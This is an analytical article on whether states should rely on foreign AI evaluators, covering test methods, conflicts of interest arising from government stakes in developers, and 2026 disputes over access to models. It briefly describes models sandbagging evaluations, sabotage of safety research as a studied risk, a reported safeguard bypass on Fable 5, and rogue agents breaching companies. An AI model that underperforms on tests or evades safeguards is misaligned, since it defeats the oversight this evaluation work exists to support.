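# Sovereignty and conflict-of-interest objections to relying on foreign AI evaluators

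## What does it mean for a state to rely on a foreign AI evaluator?

Sovereignty and conflict-of-interest objections to foreign AI evaluators are arguments against letting another state's testers determine what one's own government believes about an AI model. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models, and very few governments can test those models for dangerous abilities. The other governments rely on another body, which means they use its test results in place of their own judgement or as the main input to it. That body often belongs to the developer's home state, the state where the developer is based and whose law governs it. Critics argue that such a body may go easy on the developer or withhold its findings. Some add that a relying state gives up something important even if neither happens.

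### What an evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and records how far models get when they try to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI found that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The test network is small and undefended, and the model starts with some access to it, so the scores do not translate directly into success against a real bank or ministry.

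Other evaluations are more like exams. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and models first beat the biologists in 2024. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. In one AISI study, non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus of those with only the internet.

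All this takes resources that most governments lack. The tester needs access to the model itself, ideally before release (pre-deployment access) and with its safeguards switched off. It needs specialists to write questions that are not already on the internet and to judge the answers. It also needs computing power. In one series of hacking exercises, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens (fragments of words) per run. Some tests also require secret information, and *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that only government bodies with the right authorisation may run certain national security evaluations. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which solves the problem of access, but testers still need the other resources.

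### Why a test cannot prove a capability absent

If a model takes over the simulated network, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, stopped too early or had bad luck. An adverse finding (a report of serious danger) is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result (a report of none).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on the difference. Suppose a tester is undecided between two hypotheses: the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, or to one in 2,000. The tester sends 520 prompts and sees no harmful answer. The odds on the worse hypothesis then change by a factor of

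[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

Someone who started at 50% would still give the worse hypothesis a 44% chance. If the rates were instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean result would multiply the odds by about 0.07, and the 50% would drop to about 7%. Clean results are therefore decent evidence about frequent failures but weak evidence about rare catastrophic ones. If the worse rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds.

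Whether the model can produce the harmful output at all is a separate question, and a single reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can. Kaur shows that if the procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, the failure multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 1/ε, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A clean result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the tester sends.

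A clean result is much stronger evidence of safety when the test method is better. In Kaur's illustration, a method draws out harm 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. One failed attempt with that method provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list. A foreign government therefore needs to know how good the method was to interpret a clean result. But AISI withholds its methods for high-risk tests, to prevent misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some chemical and biological evaluators withhold their results entirely.

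The tester's effort matters as much as the number of prompts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, cites work by METR, an American non-profit evaluator, in which differences in tools and prompting changed measured ability on some tasks far more than moving from one model version to the next. AISI says it may be underestimating what models can do at their best, since it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further for a task) and gives them less computing power than they could use. The models also change. No model had completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", until a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

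A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. AISI found by 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, though it had no evidence that any did so unprompted. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that tests of behaviour give a lower bound on a model's ability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that, in practice, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

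### Who tests for governments

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of a UK ministry. It has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that AISI was the only non-American body with access to Mythos to evaluate its safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week. AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

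The United States has two official testers. The civilian one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called CAISI until autumn 2026; "super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI in general. By May 2026 it had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's tasks, which include unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

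The other American tester is the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, and developers may choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but makes no provision for foreign governments. In August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access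 to "all the models", but did not confirm that any developer had given it access to one before release (Bennet 2026, *Tim Kosiba*).

Unlike these bodies, the EU's AI Office is a regulator. It can demand information and access from developers and impose sanctions, while AISI and CAISI depend on agreements. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya joined the UK, the US and the EU as founding members of an international network of institutes in 2024. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China also have institutes.

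That makes 13 states plus the EU, whose office also serves the 25 member states that are not on the list. The United Nations has 193 members, so about 155 states have neither an institute nor a share in one. The count is rough. India, for example, was planning an institute in 2024. Some of the 13 may also be as reliant on foreign evaluators as states with no institute, if their own institutes have only a few staff and no pre-deployment access. Only two or three governments may have first-hand knowledge of the most dangerous models.

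### Three forms of reliance

The lightest form of reliance is reading a published report. Any government can do it at almost no cost, and so can journalists, academics and rival firms, who may spot mistakes. But public reports leave out a lot. AISI's trends report, for instance, gives aggregated results without naming the models behind them, so a ministry could not use it to choose between two products.

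A government can also receive confidential results. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies until December 2025. AISI also lists sharing findings with allies among its activities. Confidential results can be more specific and arrive earlier. But the evaluator has to trust the recipient state with secrets, and the recipient usually cannot show the results to outside experts for a second opinion. The evaluator also chooses what to send, and the recipient may never learn what was left out.

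A state relies most heavily on a foreign evaluator when it gives the evaluator's results legal effect. A government might permit hospitals to buy only models that a named foreign institute has tested, or accept a foreign clearance in place of its own approval. The foreign body's conclusion then has legal consequences without any local official reassessing it. This fits awkwardly with current practice, since AISI describes capabilities and does not issue licences. A state that wanted a pass or fail result would have to set the pass mark itself, and would still depend on AISI for the score. This form of reliance is also harder to undo, because ending it may require a change in the law and firms will have planned around the old rule.

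### Competence and candour

A state that relies on an evaluator has to trust that it is competent enough to find a danger and candid enough to report it. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a certain danger and an 80% chance of reporting it once found. The state then hears of the danger 64% of the time. The other 36% of the time, it sees a clean result or nothing, and it cannot tell whether the evaluator missed the danger or withheld it.

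An evaluator whose honesty nobody doubts may well lack competence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST published its first draft on uplift studies on 24 November 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Even a perfectly candid NSA would be open to Mingyan Liu's objection, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that it both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its errors.

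A state may trust a foreign evaluator's skill more than its candour. An intelligence agency knows things about real attacks that no university does, which should make it better at finding dangers. But because that knowledge is secret, a foreign government will find it harder to check whether the agency is being candid.

### The objections as arguments

The first objection is that evaluators will be lenient, meaning they will test less rigorously or judge results less strictly than the evidence warrants.

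1. The evaluator belongs to a government that treats the developer as a national champion, a firm whose success it regards as a national interest.
2. The evaluator therefore has a conflict of interest: a reason to reach a verdict other than the accurate one.
3. Evaluators in that position act on the reason often enough to distort their results.
4. The relying state cannot detect the distortion and correct for it.
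5. So a state that relies on the evaluator will believe the developer's models to be safer than they are.

Budgets, shareholdings and official mandates bear on the first premise. The second depends on who appoints the evaluator's head, who funds it and whether it needs the developer's goodwill. An evaluator may need that goodwill whatever its nationality. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), summarising a comparison of the early institutes, reports a worry about regulatory capture that is hard to remove because institutes need good relations with companies to get access to their models. The third premise is about behaviour, and the best evidence would be cases in which a home-state body and an outsider tested the same product, whether a car, an aircraft or an AI model. The fourth depends on whether anyone else can repeat the test.

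The second objection concerns withholding, which means finding something relevant to others' safety and not telling them, or telling them late.

1. Tests of frontier models sometimes reveal things of military or intelligence value, such as a new way into widely used software.
2. The home state can gain by keeping such a finding to itself.
3. The evaluator answers to the home state's government, which can keep the finding from others.
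4. The relying state would have protected itself had it known.
5. So reliance leaves a state exposed to dangers that another government already knows about.

Technical results can settle the first premise. The second depends on the kind of finding. The Singapore Consensus suggests that a country may want to tell others about a model that criminals anywhere could misuse, while methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Secrecy laws, disclosure procedures and the past handling of software flaws bear on the third premise, but the strongest evidence would be the dates when the evaluator made a finding and when other governments heard of it. Supporting the fourth premise would require a case in which a warning would have changed what the relying state did, for example by prompting it to patch its systems sooner.

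The third objection concerns epistemic dependence, which is holding a belief on someone else's authority without being able to check the grounds for it. This objection does not require any fault on the evaluator's part.

1. A state that cannot test frontier models, or examine how others test them, depends epistemically on those who can.
2. Decisions about which AI systems to admit, buy or restrict are ones that a sovereign state ought to make on grounds it can examine and contest.
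3. Lasting dependence gives the evaluator's government power over the relying state, whether or not it uses that power.
4. So reliance costs a state part of its sovereignty even if every report it receives is accurate and complete.

The first premise is about capacity, meaning staff, access, computing power and the detail in published methods. The second is a claim about what sovereignty requires, so data cannot settle it, and a critic could reply that states depend on foreign expertise for many things. The third draws on a view in political philosophy that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes from Philip Pettit and applies to AI governance. On this view, people are dominated when someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if it is never used. Rost's test is whether people subject to AI governance can challenge, review and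 override the decisions made about them. The corresponding questions for relying states are whether they can demand an evaluator's reasons, appeal against a result or turn to another evaluator.

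## What stake do governments have in the AI firms their institutes test?

The leniency objection depends on a government losing something when its own institute finds a developer's model dangerous. The government might have bought the model, invested in the firm, signed a partnership with it or promoted its products abroad, and each of these gives it a motive to prefer a clean result. But that motive can change a result only if it influences the people who run the test. It could do so through their budget, the appointment of their head, the choice of what they test, or their fear that the developer will stop giving them access. A government's stake therefore doesn't prove that its institute is biased, which only the test results can show.

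### Customer

The US government buys AI from the firms it tests. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a nominal $1. The size of the conflict depends more on how hard it would be to stop using a product than on its price. An official who has built a system around a model has reason to hope that nobody finds a fault serious enough to switch it off. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, Anthropic's model, from its systems.

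The Defense Department has no direct control over the Commerce Department's testing centre, but it includes the NSA. The defense secretary therefore oversees both a major buyer of AI models and one of the government's two official testers. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had exploited this overlap. The NSA's measurements are secret, and as of 10 September the White House had not published its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

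### Shareholder

Owning shares would tie public money to a developer's fortunes more closely than a contract would. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. By early July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had held no such talks. These reports describe only discussions and do not show whether the government acquired shares in a frontier developer later in the year.

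The talks matter even if no shares changed hands, because OpenAI was discussing a gift worth billions with the same government whose testers measure the risks of its models. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, describes the company as trying to ease political pressure over those risks and over who shares in the industry's profits.

If a government owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $50 billion. If an adverse finding then cut the share price by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper, 25 times the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. That is a small sum for a government that spends trillions of dollars a year, and the embarrassment of a failed flagship investment might matter more. The risk to the test would be greatest if one department managed both the shares and the tester's budget, because the testers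 would then know how much a bad result would cost their own superiors.

The US government already has financial interests in other technology firms. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. None of the three develops frontier models, but a government that takes a share of revenue from AI chips benefits when demand for AI grows.

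In March 2025, investment companies owned by the Chinese cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai bought stakes in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Whether Zhipu counts as a frontier developer is debatable. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A state that relies on foreign evaluators can also own part of a foreign developer, which gives it its own reasons to welcome a favorable result without asking many questions. For example, MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round.

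### Partner

The UK's ties to developers are mostly partnerships. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The OpenAI memorandum covers investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in public services, and cooperation with AISI. The science and technology ministry pursues these deals and is also AISI's parent department. A minister hoping for a new data centre might not want AISI to embarrass the investor, and has some say over AISI's funding and leadership.

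Staff also link AISI to the firms it tests. AISI advertises that its team includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CEPA credits this recruitment with helping to build companies' trust. They are also well placed to spot weak points in a model. But AISI pays less than the private sector (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so some of them will presumably go back to industry and may want to stay on good terms with it.

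Google DeepMind has an American parent company, but it is based in London and British politicians tend to treat it as a national success. AISI therefore comes closer to testing a home firm when it tests DeepMind than when it tests OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Promoter of exports

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. The department also has its own AI testing centre, and the commerce secretary is responsible for both. An adverse finding by the centre could prevent sales that other officials in the department are trying to win. A foreign state that relies on the centre's findings may be the intended customer.

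Yet in June 2026 the US government did the opposite of promoting exports when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline on 12 June, days after their release, to comply with the directive, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and complained that the directive did not specify the government's concerns.

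Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that by 27 June the administration had partly lifted the ban, and OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the users of its new model. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

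The episode counts against the idea that a government will always protect its own industry. But screening users could create another conflict of interest. Once officials have approved a model's customers, a later finding that the model is dangerous reflects badly on them as well as on the developer, which gives the officials a reason to defend their decision.

The UK can also export AI testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for paying clients, supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British firms become trusted providers, which would require a wider mandate. An industry that sells tests does better when buyers are worried about AI, so this role might push AISI towards finding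 more danger. But many of the industry's clients would be AI developers, and testing firms that depend on them have a reason to be lenient.

### When a government quarrels with its own developer

The June order is hard to interpret because Anthropic was suing the same administration at the time. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company had refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

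Two courts then reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin attributed the government's actions to "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

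On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

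Both designations were official security judgements about an AI developer, though neither tested what a model can do. A federal judge found that anger had shaped one of them. Hostility could influence a real test in the same ways as favouritism, and the NSA reports to Hegseth.

An evaluator who invents a danger is easier to catch than one who overlooks it, because anyone with access to the model can try to reproduce the reported failure. Selective effort is also harder to detect than invention. If testers spend four weeks attacking one company's model and one week attacking a rival's, every failure they report may be real, but the comparison could still mislead a state choosing between two American suppliers into picking the more dangerous one.

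The quarrel also shows that a government may favour one domestic firm over another. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed. Departments also differ in how they treat the same firm. The Commerce Department's testing centre had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic by May, two months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

### Reasons to test strictly

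A home government also has a strong reason to want accurate results, because it uses the models itself. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to the trade site Nextgov. A dangerous flaw the testers missed could harm those users before it harmed anyone in a state that relies on their results. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a senior official said in September that the White House wanted to review new models before foreign partners saw them, so that it could secure American systems first.

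This incentive does not fully protect states that rely on another government's tests. A government can test strictly for its own purposes but publish a milder account of the results. It also has less reason to look for problems that mainly affect other countries, such as safeguards that fail in a language few of its citizens speak.

AISI has found many problems in American models. CEPA reports that AISI uncovered major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. In GPT-5, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. (CEPA's author is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google DeepMind is one of the companies that give AISI access.) These findings are good evidence that AISI tests thoroughly, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in a serious dispute, since a company that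 fixes a flaw before release has little reason to resent the people who found it.

### The UK's dependence on access

The UK mostly tests other countries' models, so it has less reason than the US to protect the developers as national champions. But AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, and much of its value to the British government depends on keeping the "priority access to top models" that it advertises to job applicants.

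The risk of losing access could influence even an evaluator that cares only about safety. Suppose AISI expects to test ten more models from a developer, and that publishing a harsh report would add a 10% chance of being cut off before the next one. On average, AISI would lose one future evaluation by publishing. It might reasonably decide to soften its wording or raise the problem in private. If it did so every time, the states that rely on its reports would get a slightly too positive picture. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that dislikes AISI's findings could turn to another evaluator and still advertise outside testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

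AISI lost access to some new models in September 2026, though apparently not because of anything it had published. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which AISI reportedly could not test either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House had asked both companies to wait until the US government had tested their models. A senior official's explanation began with "Because they're American companies".

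The administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release.

AISI therefore depends on the American government as well as on American companies. It might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the White House, even if the developer did not object. This matters to any state using AISI as a check on American testers, because the US government can influence when the check takes place. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI would need legislation to compel access. Such a law would reduce AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill, but an American developer would still have to obey an American export order.

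## How dependable have the US and UK institutes been since 2025?

A state that relies on a foreign institute's results for its own decisions needs that institute to keep its mandate, its staff and its access to new models. Since early 2025 the British and American governments have both rewritten their institutes' mandates. In 2026 the US government also twice restricted foreigners' access to new American models.

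### The British mandate

The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The UK institute's tests seem to have changed less than its name. AISI was already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in May 2024. Before the renaming, it described its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the current mission statement as "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

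AISI also kept researching a broad range of topics. The publications it has listed since February 2025 include studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and whether a model would sabotage safety research. No title mentions bias or discrimination, but none from the year before the renaming does either. A government worried about how a model treats its minorities should therefore look elsewhere for evaluations, and that was probably already true in 2024.

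AISI has changed directors since December 2025, when Adam Beaumont held the post. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. Its budget looks secure compared with those of its peers. Stan notes that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

### The American mandate

The US institute changed more sharply. NIST set it up in November 2023 after an executive order from President Biden. The order also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, and President Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

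On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

Much of the testing work survived, including the unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. But the centre also became industry's main point of contact in the government. It was to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", search the adversaries' systems for backdoors, and help to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". It was also to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, a task NIST still lists for it.

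People disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement describing "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks supports both views, since the centre kept its old work and gained new work with different aims. It also kept working with its British partner. The two institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024 and jointly assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

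### Why the instruction on foreign regulation matters

The instruction creates a conflict of interest inside the testing body because it makes the conflicting motive part of the centre's job. With a government shareholding or a defence contract, a critic has to explain how the motive influences the testers.

Suppose a South American government is drafting a law to keep AI models out of its power companies until the models pass a hacking test. The best evidence for such a law would be a report from the US centre that a popular American model can break into industrial control systems. Publishing that report would strengthen the case for a rule that the centre may then have to oppose as burdensome. Its staff could avoid the problem without falsifying a result, by publishing late, describing the result in general terms, or testing something else.

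The instruction might do less harm than this suggests. It covers only "unnecessary" regulation, which in principle leaves room to accept a rule that the evidence justifies. The centre could also assign diplomacy and testing to different people. The same statement requires it to find vulnerabilities in systems developed in the US as well as abroad. But the US government decides what counts as unnecessary, and the mandate does not mention any interest foreign users might have in stricter rules.

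Because the instruction is public, relying states can allow for it. They can give more weight to an adverse finding about an American model, which the centre had a reason not to publish, and less to a clean result. Suppose a state thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the evaluator detects 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator reports everything it finds, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 50% to about 17%. If it reports only half of what it finds, the chance falls only to about 38%. The state would need to estimate the reporting rate to know which figure to use, and it can't do that from the mandate.

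### Directors, money and the White House

By late 2026 the US centre had also lost two directors. The first lost the job in April, within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, and other staff have left.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, the money would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. That is a small team to test several frontier developers' models for three kinds of dangerous capability while also working on standards and foreign regulation. A state that relies on the centre therefore has to doubt its competence, even if it trusts its honesty. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre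 more money and support. The request is sensible, but the centre would then benefit from lobbying by a company it tests.

The renaming in autumn 2026 gave the centre its third name in under 18 months. Soon afterwards, the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but issued a statement promising "continued U.S. leadership" in the field.

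Critics fear that a White House that wants the industry to do well could have the centre soften or withhold its findings. The centre had already stopped publishing its evaluations by August. Others argue that closer ties to the president could give a tiny office more prominence and perhaps more funding. An evaluator that senior officials listen to may also find it easier to get models from developers.

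The centre could gain money and influence at home while foreign readers learn less from it, because a White House that takes the tests seriously may want to see the results before anyone else. States that rely on the centre would have more reason for optimism if Congress raised its budget and it got a permanent director, and above all if it published an adverse finding about a major American developer.

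The arrangement's informality is itself a problem. A formal reporting line normally comes with a written record of who receives a draft and who may change it. Without that record, a foreign ministry cannot tell whether the White House only read a finding or edited it, and the centre's own staff may not be sure what they can refuse.

### The June order

The access problems began with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reported that the company released both on 9 June 2026, Fable to the public and Mythos mostly to vetted organisations. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have broken Fable's safeguards.

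The export order that followed on 12 June covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. A nationality rule is very hard to apply on a shared cloud service, so Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Stanciuc notes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips or other hardware. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

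The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

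AISI, the US government and private organisations tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The US government then acted on what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. A foreign state could not tell whether American officials knew something that AISI had missed or whether they had overreacted to a minor flaw. Anthropic had an interest in the overreaction explanation, and officials had not published the evidence that would have settled the question.

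The partial lifting of the ban on 26 June let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Foreign access returned later in the summer. AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so the British testers regained access within six weeks of an order whose wording covered them too.

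An order like this cuts off foreign customers and foreign testers together. States may most need to know about the models they are least likely to get, because a hacker in another country could use those models to attack them. Jones recalls that an earlier Mythos model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, and that Canada's finance minister considered it serious enough to need the attention of all finance ministers.

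### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

At that point it could still have been one company's decision about one unusual model. Mythos 5.1, intended for cybersecurity and the life sciences, had looser safeguards than a public model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week, even though OpenAI rated that model's hacking ability "critical". The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

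The government's part became clear on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to hold back new models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

The stated aim of securing American systems first, which Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports, responded to a real danger. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that rogue AI agents had breached several companies weeks earlier. A model that finds flaws quickly is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, so a government might reasonably want a head start.

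But that argument is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a small group, so delay could keep its abilities out of other hands. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's two new GPT-6 models had already launched when news of the request came out. Keeping AISI away from a launched model does little to stop ordinary customers from using it against American computers. It mainly prevents British specialists from testing the model early or with its safeguards off.

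The official who spoke to Politico also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with the previous months, when AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch and AISI tested Astra around the time of its release. The official may have meant only that American agencies should test first. If so, the administration had not told the states that use AISI's results about that rule.

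The administration is usually said to have dropped the request after 17 days, counting from the Politico story to the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. AISI had gone 40 days without at least one of the most capable models, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The administration did not publicly explain the reversal, which came two days after its AI task force told developers to report security incidents.

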